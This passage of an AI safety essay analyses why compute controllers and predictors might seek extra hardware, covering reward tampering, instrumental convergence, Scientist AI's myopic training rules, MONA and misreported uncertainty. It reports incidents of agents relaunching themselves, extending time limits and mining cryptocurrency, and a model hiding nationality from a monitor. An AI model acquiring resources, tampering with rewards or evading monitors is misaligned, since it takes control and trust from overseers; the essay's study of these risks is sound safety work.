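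People have long disputed how much this restriction achieves in chess programs. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), an essay by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, describes a chess robot that needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro argues that its harmless goal would therefore motivate it to break into computers and rob banks. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) replies that this is impossible by definition, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that people defined for it.

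The reply is right about a program that can only output chess moves or samples. It is much weaker for a system that writes and runs code, because that system's search space already includes opening network connections, editing files and starting copies of itself. Its designers may never have thought about most of these options, but the system can still find them.

The penalty also has to cover every way the program can compute. If a developer penalizes only the program's own samples, computation on somebody else's machine carries no penalty. The program might also edit the counter that records its samples, which would remove the penalty without adding any computing power. This would be a form of reward tampering, in which an AI gains control of the mechanism that rewards it. Bengio and colleagues cite a result that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximizing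 reward when tampering is feasible.

### A longer horizon

More computing power is more valuable to a controller that counts later queries as well as the current one. Suppose an action carries a penalty of 0.05 but removes the penalty on all later samples. When a query's samples split as evenly as possible, the program normally stops after nine, with 0.018 in accumulated penalties and an expected squared error of 0.021. The action could save at most the sum of the two, about 0.039, so a controller that counts only this query declines it.

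Over ten such queries, the saved penalties alone come to 0.18, so a controller that adds up its score over all ten will take the action before the first query. Only the number of queries in the sum has changed, not the controller's formula, options or measure of accuracy.

The later queries don't need to count fully. Suppose each query counts for two thirds as much as the one before it. Over an endless series of evenly split queries, the saved penalties add up to

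$$\frac{0.018}{1 - 2/3} = 0.054$$

which is still more than 0.05. A controller can therefore give most of its weight to the next few queries and still take an action whose effects are permanent.

Raising the penalty for the action deters a controller with a short horizon much more effectively than one with a long horizon. On a single query, the expected squared error cannot exceed 0.25, so no controller limited to that query would accept a penalty above 0.25 in exchange for free samples. A controller with a long horizon would accept a penalty of 50 if it expected about 2,800 evenly split queries. A service that answers a million queries a day would answer that many in about four minutes.

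A long horizon also has ordinary uses. Suppose saving the nine samples from one query carries a penalty of 0.001. Saving them doesn't improve the current answer, so a per-query controller never does it. But if the same question comes back, the saved samples reduce the program's penalties by 0.018. A controller with a longer horizon therefore saves them whenever the chance of a repeat is above about 6 per cent. This gives developers who want a fast service a reason to let the controller count later queries, and the same horizon makes the hardware attractive.

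This can happen even if the controller has no memory, because hardware it obtains during one query is still there for the next. It depends on whether training gave the controller credit for the later savings. The training rules proposed for Scientist AI are meant to prevent that credit.

### The Riemann hypothesis machine

A classic thought experiment takes both kinds of growth to the extreme. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with suggesting that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the machine turns the whole Solar System, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

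The machine's goal is extremely narrow. It concerns one mathematical statement, whose truth the machine can't affect. Even a single query with no deadline gives the machine enough time to build and use more hardware.

The value-of-computation formula shows that the possible gain must also be large enough to justify the computation. Suppose a program gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 and is scored by squared error. Its expected error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so settling the question can improve its expected score by no more than that. If every computation carries a penalty of 0.002, a limit proved by Hay and colleagues implies that the best policy runs fewer than 24 computations on average, so a sensible controller would not seize a planet to improve its score.

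If computation is free, there is no such limit, because every computation that might shift the estimate even slightly is worth running. Even a proof would not end the search, because it might contain an error and another check would have some value. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips, which could keep recounting them because it would never be completely certain of the total.

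The danger in Minsky's example therefore depends as much on the lack of a penalty for computation as on the goal. A small penalty on every computation would prevent the disaster, but a penalty on only the machine's own tokens would not, because the supercomputers it built would do their work without adding to its token count.

### Instrumental convergence

Minsky's machine illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals pursue similar subgoals, such as acquiring resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have tendencies such as self-improvement unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2013) adds that systems will prefer to get resources sooner because they can then use them for longer. The strength of this reason depends on the system's horizon, since a per-query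 controller can use new hardware only until it answers.

In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) limits the thesis to sufficiently intelligent agents whose goals fall within a wide range, which doesn't necessarily include every possible goal. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea by proving that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep more options open. Their theorem concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't by itself predict what a trained network will do.

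In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis, supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds that rationality would bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. But he does not find better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources or improve its own intelligence.

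Gallow's result is less reassuring about a controller of inference, because nobody chooses its objective at random. Developers reward it for accuracy and penalize it for computing. More computing power improves accuracy and cheaper computing reduces the penalty, so both directly serve the objective. A controller with this objective would nearly always have a use for a data centre, provided it could get one and had time to use it, whereas an agent with random desires might not. Which actions and how many queries the controller's objective covers matter much more here than whether the thesis holds for most goals.

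An objective about the system's own beliefs doesn't avoid the problem either. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* reports Daniel Dewey's argument that even an inward-looking system that rewards itself may continue to acquire resources to prevent interruption. The controller in the earlier example minimizes its own uncertainty and has no goal about the bank. With a long horizon and the ability to request hardware, it could still benefit from more computing power, which could make it more certain about later queries.

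### Forecasts that win more computing power

A predictor that cannot buy hardware might still obtain it by influencing the people who can. In his 2025 talk, Bengio warned that if developers train a system to reduce its prediction errors after deployment, it will have an incentive to make biased predictions that lead engineers to give it more computing power. He extended the warning to systems controlling humans to gain access to data centres.

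Suppose engineers ask the program how likely it is that demand for its forecasts will double next year, and will buy more hardware if the answer is above 80 per cent. The program's actual estimate is 30 per cent. Reporting 90 per cent raises the expected squared error on this query by (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36. If the new hardware then reduces the error on every later query by 0.001, the program makes up the loss after 360 queries.

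A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, although it makes an honest forecast the best choice on any query considered alone. The dishonest forecast lowers total error by changing the conditions under which the program answers later queries. Unlike the forecast that alarms depositors, it can do this without coming true.

Bengio's warning also covers interactions that the system only anticipates. A predictor could learn to model how engineers respond to forecasts, then calculate which forecast would lead to the lowest future error, even if it never influenced a real engineer during training. Isolating the system during training is therefore not enough if its objective includes future errors that it can predict.

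In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a persistent goal of accurate prediction would lead to subgoals such as acquiring resources. They reply that the Predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its deployed answers. Their safety argument also covers harm from accumulating resources, such as a system concentrating economic, computational or political resources in one actor, possibly itself, beyond a stated threshold. They argue that this would take many misleading answers that together steer towards the same result, and that a system that did it without deceiving its evaluators about its abilities or intentions would have to misjudge harm over an even wider range of queries.

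Bengio and colleagues expect long series of coordinated errors to be rare. Their argument is more convincing when applied to a takeover of the world's data centres than to a modest increase in computing power, which would not require such a series. In the example about demand, a single dishonest forecast was enough, and a controller that can request hardware directly needs only one favourable decision. Such a step might do little harm by itself.

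### Documented cases

Several AI systems have taken extra computing time or used computing power for something their developers did not intend. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, which used language models to write code, run experiments and report the results. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* quotes Sakana's account of three incidents. In one, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and running processes multiplied until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its work at every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

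The third incident is the closest to the action that makes later samples free. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. A news report carried in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* describes this as the system modifying its own code. The code that Sakana released suggests something less dramatic, because the time limit was probably in an experiment file that the system was supposed to edit, and the released instructions did not forbid changing it.

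Extending the limit would also have helped the experiment in progress, so the incident is not evidence of a long horizon. It mainly shows how many actions become available to a system that can edit code. Neither account mentions a controller trained to allocate computation. A language model trained on examples of programmers fixing a timeout by raising it could have reproduced that pattern.

A more serious case involves ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning to complete software tasks. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), a cloud firewall first detected both attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. The alerts then recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

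The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts included no instructions to do either, and neither was necessary for the tasks.

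Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) points out that cryptocurrency gives AI agents a way into the economy, where they could set up businesses and exchange funds. An agent might therefore mine it to buy more computing power later, much as Omohundro's chess robot would seek money. But *Let It Flow* does not report that ROME spent any money or that the mining helped it with a task. Mining instead took processors away from training, leaving less computation for the agent's intended work.

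The team describes the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. The logs are good evidence that the agent started the mining, but they don't show why. The team reports no experiment that varied the reward or task length to see whether the mining changed. It also doesn't mention a learned compute controller in its account of the incidents, so the case shows that a trained agent can divert computing power, but not that learning to budget inference led it to do so.

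The AutoThink model described earlier did learn its reasoning budget. It learned to reason at length while keeping its bonus for direct answers, which is a small example of finding computation that carries no penalty. But all the extra computation was in the model's own output and was used only to answer the question at hand.

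## Training rules that confine the controller to the current query

A controller will learn to acquire hardware for later queries only if training gives it credit for the savings on those queries. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that withhold this credit. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and has to forecast the result. He can forecast accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. This strategy improves his score on matches he is about to play, but not on matches from before he was born.

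### Withholding credit for later effects

Each training run uses a fixed dataset. Suppose the Predictor forecasts a bank failure, depositors panic, and the bank fails. The developers may record the failure, but only in a larger dataset for a later training run. That run will favour networks that explain the failure well, whether or not an earlier forecast caused it.

Training must not favour a Predictor because of the real or predicted effects of its deployed answers. This ban applies to the loss, the weight-update rule, and the choice of which saved copy of the network to release. A company would break it by giving two copies to different users and keeping the one that made fewer errors, even if both copies had learned only from old records.

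The Predictor is also stateless, so it cannot carry information from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an extra safeguard, although any hardware the Predictor had obtained would still be available for the next query.

The Predictor still has to learn to forecast consequences, because the Scaffold queries it for the probability that an answer will cause harm. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a bank having bad loans, and uses this to estimate the probability of a panic. If the two probabilities are inconsistent, training could correct this by changing either one. Changing the first would let a forecast about the future alter the system's account of the past.

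A stop-gradient prevents this. It makes backpropagation treat a number as a constant when calculating how to adjust the weights. The training objective can then have two parts:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};\, D) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}};\, \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}}))$$

Here *D* is the fixed dataset, *Q*_past stands for predictions about the data and their causes, *Q*_future stands for predictions about consequences, and sg is the stop-gradient. Training can now change the forecast of a panic to fit the estimate about the loans, but not the estimate to fit the forecast. The separation may be incomplete, because if the same weights produce both predictions, adjusting them to improve one can still shift the other.

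### Shuffling the future

A developer could obey the ban on explicit signals and still build in a preference by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a mathematical condition based on shuffles of the future. A shuffle, σ, matches every possible world with one that has the same past, and every event with an event of equal prior probability. Swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin is a shuffle, but swapping rain and no rain in Montreal is not, because they are not equally likely.

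A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same probability to every pair of matching queries:

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

The exact posterior meets this condition, but a real network almost certainly will not at the start of training, because its errors are uneven. The condition therefore applies to the training process instead. The objective must give a Predictor and its shuffled version the same score, and the update rule must treat the two alike.

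In the paper's main example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. Publishing any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 makes it the true probability, so the Predictor could steer the marker without ever giving a wrong one.

Swapping left and right throughout the future is a shuffle. An invariant Predictor must therefore push equally hard in opposite directions at mirror-image positions. If it forecasts 0.7 at +5, it must forecast 0.3 at −5, and at 0 it must forecast 0.5. This rules out some ways of steering the marker but not others:

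| Forecast of a step to the right | Effect on the marker | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 below +10, 0.25 above it | Pulls it to +10 from both sides | No |
| 0.75 left of 0, 0.25 right of 0 | Pulls it back to 0 | Yes |
| 0.25 left of 0, 0.75 right of 0 | Pushes it away from 0 on either side | Yes |

A Predictor with a fixed destination at +10 fails the condition because it forecasts 0.75 at both +5 and −5. Bengio and colleagues note that the condition still allows steering towards 0, because the mirror does not move 0. They add that the protection depends on how many shuffles exist and whether the Predictor's query language can express them, but they do not analyse this. In a variant where the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, rotations are also shuffles, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer towards any particular position.

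The last row of the table matters for a controller that prefers a predictable world. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a self-fulfilling forecast of 0.75 has an error of 0.1875. Pushing the marker away from 0 therefore passes the mirror test and cuts the error by a quarter whenever the marker is not at 0. A training objective that rewarded low error after deployment would also pass, because a Predictor and its mirror image make equally large errors.

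Bengio and colleagues do not make this calculation. They argue that the formal condition excludes objectives that reward one outcome over an equally likely alternative, and they leave the exact relationship between this condition and the explicit ban for future work. In this example, only the explicit ban excludes the objective, because error measured after deployment is a consequence of deployment.

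### Two ways to score a compute controller

The closest the paper comes to a rule for compute controllers is an appendix passage about tools. A tool call must reduce the error on the current query, and its result may reach the Predictor only as context for that query. If a learned component selects the calls, its measure of success must be improvement in the training objective *J*, not an effect in the world. Bengio and colleagues do not apply this rule to a controller that decides how many samples to draw, but the extension is straightforward.

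With a penalty of 0.002 per sample, the sampling program's best fixed budget was seven samples. If training uses past questions and a fixed penalty, it favours a controller that always takes seven samples over one that always takes 11, because the expected squared error plus the total penalty is 0.0325 for seven and 0.0348 for 11.

Now suppose that training measures errors and penalties after deployment. Engineers notice that the second controller keeps their machines busy, so they buy hardware that halves the penalty per sample. They buy nothing for the first controller, whose machines are often idle:

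| Samples per query | Total on fixed data | Total after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 11 | 0.0348 | 0.0238 |

Training now favours the controller that takes 11 samples. It strengthens the controller's habit of heavy sampling because the engineers respond to that habit. The controller does not need to represent the engineers or plan to influence them.

The tool rule lacks a penalty for computing, which a compute controller needs. The objective *J* measures only how far the Predictor is from the posterior, so if a controller were trained on *J* alone, nothing in its training would favor stopping. Adding a penalty to *J* could move its minimum away from the posterior. A designer could avoid this by penalizing only the controller, as Pascanu and colleagues did with the manager in their spaceship task.

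The designer would also have to fix the penalty in advance. If the penalty followed the real electricity bill or users' real waiting time, the controller could get credit for changing either, even if all its errors came from old data.

### The safety bound

With these rules, training gives no direct reward for causing harm, but it could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of this. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the Scaffold's safety check raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with releasing no predictions. (A rise of 0.7 in the log-odds roughly doubles a small probability.) They then group all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. At every step of training,

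$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*_shell is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous in any band before training. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training can multiply this share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

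The proof is short because the result follows from the definitions once *C*_bad exists. Whether the bound is reassuring depends on the sizes of *C*_bad and *R*_shell, and neither can be calculated directly in practice. *C*_bad might be small because training has no signal pointing towards harm, and *R*_shell might be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band could refute a proposed value of *R*_shell, but a failed search would not prove that they are rare.

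The overall safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe to deploy behind the same check. Checking each answer separately does not establish this. Suppose the Scaffold releases 100 answers, and each raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.05. If these increases add up, the probability of the harm rises from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, accordingly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

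### One controller behind many errors

A controller that handles every query is a hard test of the claim that coordinated errors are rare, because, as in the chatbot example, a single bias could cause thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues do not examine such a controller, but a more detailed bound in an appendix makes it possible to work out how one would affect their argument. After training, the dangerous share of a band is at most

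$$\exp\big(K_{\text{train}} + K_{\text{init}} + \ln N - d\,\Psi\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of error patterns that could produce the harm. The effective dimension, *d*, is roughly the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how rare each harmful pattern is per dimension. *K*_init allows for initial networks that fall into harmful patterns more often than they would under a neutral reference distribution. *K*_train allows for training that makes those patterns more common.

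In the simplest case, errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose a band has a million dimensions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1 per cent of a Predictor's squared error lies in those dimensions. If 2 per cent would make it dangerous, the dangerous share under the neutral reference is at most

$$\exp\Big[-\tfrac{d}{2}\Big(0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.98\ln\tfrac{0.98}{0.99}\Big)\Big] \approx 10^{-850}$$

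Now suppose a shared controller makes errors rise and fall together in groups of 1,000 queries. Only 1,000 independent dimensions remain, and ten of them matter for the harm. The averages are the same as before, but the bound is now 0.14. These numbers are invented, and the paper does not apply its formula this way. The example illustrates that the protection comes from the number of independent errors, which a shared controller can drastically reduce.

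Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely with little change in loss. They reply that harmful errors should increase the loss, because training must give a minimum weight to questions about harm.

This reply works well against a controller with a large bias. Thousands of wrong answers would raise the loss noticeably, and training could correct them all by adjusting one component. A small bias near the release threshold is harder to remove. If the Scaffold withholds answers with a risk of 5 per cent or more, a controller that lowers the estimate from 6 to 4 per cent causes the answer to be released but adds only 0.0004 to the squared error.

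A penalty for computing could also make such a controller more common. Bengio and colleagues expect *K*_train to be small because training can favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something training responds to. Saving computation could be one such thing. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 in a given band is dangerous, but one in 20 is dangerous among those that compute least, because they stop too soon on safety questions. Training that rewards saving computation could then multiply the dangerous share by up to 50, even though no reward depends on the effect of an answer.

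The paper suggests looking for such correlations by comparing Predictors with similar losses and testing whether features such as their gradients predict dangerous behaviour. A developer with a learned compute controller could test the amount of computation in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that needs no limit on *C*_bad. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the check, the trained system becomes equally safe. A system that needs a compute controller has limited computation by definition, so it does not meet this condition.

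### Whether myopic training produces myopic reasoning

Training is myopic if each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. This restricts what training reinforces but does not directly determine how far ahead the trained network plans. Alignment researchers have disagreed about how much the restriction achieves. In *Partial Agency*, a 2019 forum post, Abram Demski discussed systems that steer the world through some of their effects but not others, and linked the idea to stop-gradients. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to want such systems in their paper on learned optimization. A network that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later must have an objective that extends beyond the current training update. A network whose objective is limited to the current answer has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of later ones.

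In 2020, Richard Ngo argued against relying on myopic training. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe his concern as the risk that a network learns to optimize while it is running, whatever the training signal covers. They agree that myopic training removes only one source of long plans. For example, if developers give a model a stable character, it may follow plans that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Language models also write coherent paragraphs even though training scores them one token at a time.

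These arguments suggest that a per-query objective removes a compute controller's reward for acquiring hardware but not its ability to plan for it. A network that learned about data centres from its training text could still represent such a plan. Whether it would act on the plan depends on what else it learned in training, which the rule against learning to imitate people's goals is meant to limit.

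### Incentives that reappear

Training that looks myopic can still reward later benefits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, even though pursuing it would improve the learner's score. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive without changing the reward.

They tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. A learner that gives no weight to future rewards should defect anyway.

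Agents trained using REINFORCE with no weight on future rewards almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still gave no weight to future rewards, but those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation were more likely to be copied.

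Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, sometimes failed without any such comparison. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although it too gave no weight to future rewards. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where earlier cooperation had already raised the reward. Q-learning then partly credited that reward to the current move.

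A similar supervised test was a small version of the case where a dishonest demand forecast wins more hardware. The model had to predict two quantities, and the best forecast for each was zero. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training settled on the honest forecasts, but population-based training often produced the forecast above 0.5.

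Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentives again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received the benefits of its actions. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, though it stayed as high as 20 per cent in one. The method did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also shifted users' interests further.

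A company could unintentionally reveal the same kind of incentive in a compute controller by trying several controllers each month and keeping the one with the lowest total of errors and computing charges. This would favour controllers that had improved their own later conditions. The ban on selecting saved copies by their results after deployment covers this case. A training program could have the same fault if it left saved samples or extra processors in place between training queries, so the developers would need to reset the machine before each query.

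### Rewarding foresight without rewarding outcomes

A strictly per-query controller also gives up useful foresight, such as saving samples in case a question comes back. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, restores some foresight by adding an overseer's judgement to the immediate reward:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what the action leads to. Training maximizes the sum one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a causal model of training, that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action look sensible.

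The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its later code could pass easily. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

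Another task required a model to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances, without triggering a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

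In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. The agent could earn a second reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that planned over a long enough horizon learned to do this, but an agent trained with MONA did not. However, when Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

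The most relevant finding for a compute controller comes from a version of the loan task in which the developers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to pass nationality through the summary. Basing approval on real or simulated outcomes therefore brings back the incentive that myopic training was supposed to remove.

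A developer could use this distinction to let a controller save samples. If an overseer decides in advance that saving them is worthwhile for common questions, the controller can earn approval for doing so on the current query. If the reward instead depends on avoiding later penalties, the controller also has a reason to prefer anything else that lowers them, including more hardware.

The evidence for MONA comes from two-step language tasks and a toy grid, so it is weak evidence about a controller that handles millions of queries. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance, because an agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. They do not recommend the method for current systems.

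### Planning within one query

A per-query objective can still reward long plans, because one query may involve thousands of samples and many tool calls. Some of this planning is necessary. In the tornado example, the first simulation was useful only because a second could follow. Training therefore has to credit the controller for every action that helps the current answer, however early it occurred.

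The controller would also get credit for more drastic steps. If a query lasts a week and the controller can spend money, renting a data centre on the first day may be the best way to improve the answer. Doing so would reduce the error on the current query, as the tool rule requires. Minsky's hypothetical machine, which takes over resources to solve the Riemann hypothesis, also has only one question to answer.

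Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. A compute controller's steps could vary in size depending on what each computation can affect. The controller could get delayed credit for samples and simulations that change only its own beliefs, while each purchase, network request or change to the machine would need separate approval, given before anyone knew whether it had improved the answer.

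## When reported uncertainty decides the inference budget

Training can lead a controller to misreport uncertainty even when its objective covers only the current query. Suppose a network estimates how uncertain its answer is, and a program uses that estimate to set the inference budget. The budget affects both the answer's error and the penalty for computing. The estimate is therefore also an action, and training can push it towards whatever value produces the best budget, whether or not that value describes the uncertainty well.

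Oh and Gobet describe a theory of human memory in which monitoring sends information up to a supervising process, and control sends decisions back down. Here, reported uncertainty is monitoring and the budget is control. The conflict arises when training uses the results of the control decision to adjust the monitoring signal. The same thing happened with the forecast that alarmed depositors, but in this case the report only has to change how long the network computes, and the network doesn't need a goal about the world.

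### How the price of a sample distorts the report

Suppose a network answers by averaging *k* samples, and *v* is the variance of a single sample, which measures how much the samples differ. The expected squared error of the average is *v*/*k*. The program that sets the budget, the allocator, receives a reported variance *r* and puts a price of *c* on each sample. It chooses the *k* that minimizes *r*/*k* + *ck*, which is

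$$k = \sqrt{r/c}$$

The network's own loss depends on the true variance, and training may charge a different price per sample, *c*′. This loss is *v*/*k* + *c*′*k*, and it is lowest when *k* is √(*v*/*c*′). The network cannot set *k* directly, but it obtains this value by reporting

$$r = v\,\frac{c}{c'}$$

For example, let *v* be 0.25, *c* be 0.001 and *c*′ be 0.004. Reporting the true variance of 0.25 gives the network about 16 samples and a loss of 0.079. Reporting 0.0625 gives it about 8 samples and a loss of 0.063, so training favours understating the variance by a factor of four. When each sample is weighted by the allocator's *c*, this understatement raises the total of error and computing from 0.032 to 0.040.

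A network whose per-sample penalty is lower than the allocator's overstates its uncertainty instead. If its penalty *c*′ is 0.00025, it reports a variance of 1 and gets about 32 samples. If its penalty is zero, every increase in the report lowers its loss, so the overstatement has no limit. When each sample is either true or false, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, and the allocator can reject any higher report. But a network with a true variance of 0.05 could still report 0.25 and get 16 samples instead of 7. Accurate reporting minimizes the network's loss only when the two penalties are equal.

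Training and the allocator could easily penalize samples differently by accident. A developer might base the allocator's penalty on the cost of electricity, then add a length penalty to training because users like short answers. Training would then penalize each sample more than the allocator does, and the network would learn to understate its uncertainty.

In economics, principal-agent theory studies people who rely on a better-informed agent with different interests. A department manager who benefits from a large budget without paying for it tends to request too much, a practice called budget padding. If head office responds by cutting every request by a fifth, managers can ask for a quarter more. An allocator has the same problem if it tries to correct the understated reports by multiplying them by four. With further training, the network would divide its reports by four again and still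 get eight samples.

A developer has two advantages over head office. Head office can only guess at a manager's interests, but the developer writes the network's loss and can set *c*′ equal to *c*. The developer can also rerun the same query with a different budget to check what the extra samples were worth.

### Adding a score for the report

The developer could score the report as well as the answer. Half the squared difference between two extra samples is an unbiased estimate of *v*, so the training program can penalize the squared gap between the report and this estimate. On its own, this proper scoring rule would make honesty optimal. Combined with the effect of the budget, and leaving out a constant, it gives the loss

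$$L(r) = \frac{v}{k(r)} + c'\,k(r) + \eta\,(r-v)^2$$

where η is the weight on the score. Near the honest report, the scoring penalty grows with the square of the misreport, so a tiny misreport adds almost nothing. The budget terms change in direct proportion to a small misreport, with a slope of (*c*′ − *c*)/(2√(*cv*)). Some misreport therefore lowers the total loss whenever the prices differ, however large η is. With the same numbers as before, the best reports are:

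| Weight on the score | Reported variance | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.074 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 15.7 |
| Honest report | 0.250 | 15.8 |

The score also limits overstatement. With a weight of 1, a network that is not penalized for samples would report 0.265 and get about 16 of them.

A heavy enough score makes the distortion negligible here because the budget changes smoothly with the report. Many allocators use a cutoff instead, such as a level of uncertainty above which a model reasons at length. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a cutoff of this type, where several AI agents report their confidence and only the highest reports win further attention. If crossing the cutoff brings a benefit *b* and requires a misreport of size *d*, misreporting pays whenever

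$$b > \eta d^2$$

Suppose a larger budget is worth 0.01 to the network and η is 1. A network whose honest report falls within 0.1 of the cutoff gains by misreporting to cross it. Raising η to 100 shrinks that distance to 0.01, but no finite η reduces it to zero. The budget decision is closest on these queries, so a small misreport can change it.

### Training the report without the budget

A developer can remove the incentive by placing a stop-gradient (sg) between the budget and the report. The allocator still uses the report to set the budget:

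$$k = \sqrt{\text{sg}(r)/c}$$

Only the score now trains the report. Bengio and colleagues require a similar block for the answers that Scientist AI releases.

Blocking gradients is harder in a reasoning model that states its confidence in words. REINFORCE makes every word in a successful response more likely, including those stating the confidence, and the response may have succeeded because the stated confidence led to a good budget. The developer would have to reward the stated confidence separately, using only its score. Choosing between saved copies of the network by their total loss would also bring the incentive back, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

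Another remedy is to set some budgets at random and train the report only on those queries. The report cannot affect a random budget, so it can improve only the score, whatever the training algorithm. In the running example, giving 5 per cent of queries either 4 or 64 samples, with equal chances, raises the average total of error and computing by about 6 per cent. If the report were also trained on the remaining queries, a network that could recognize the random ones might report honestly on those and misreport on the rest.

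The random audits that Zhou and colleagues propose are weaker on their own, because the report still determines who gets selected. An audit checks outcomes for only a random share of the agents and weights each one more heavily to make up for the unchecked ones. This preserves the average incentive but makes the payments noisier. When audits covered a tenth of the agents, the variance of the payments was 15 times higher than with full auditing in one task and 30 times higher in another.

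Their mechanism therefore also cancels the benefit of being selected, an idea from a 2011 paper by Craig Boutilier, and charges each agent for the value the others lose when it is selected. If many queries shared a fixed pool of samples, a similar charge would make the price of an extra sample equal to its value to the other queries. An allocator dividing the pool efficiently would use the same price, so *c*′ would equal *c*.

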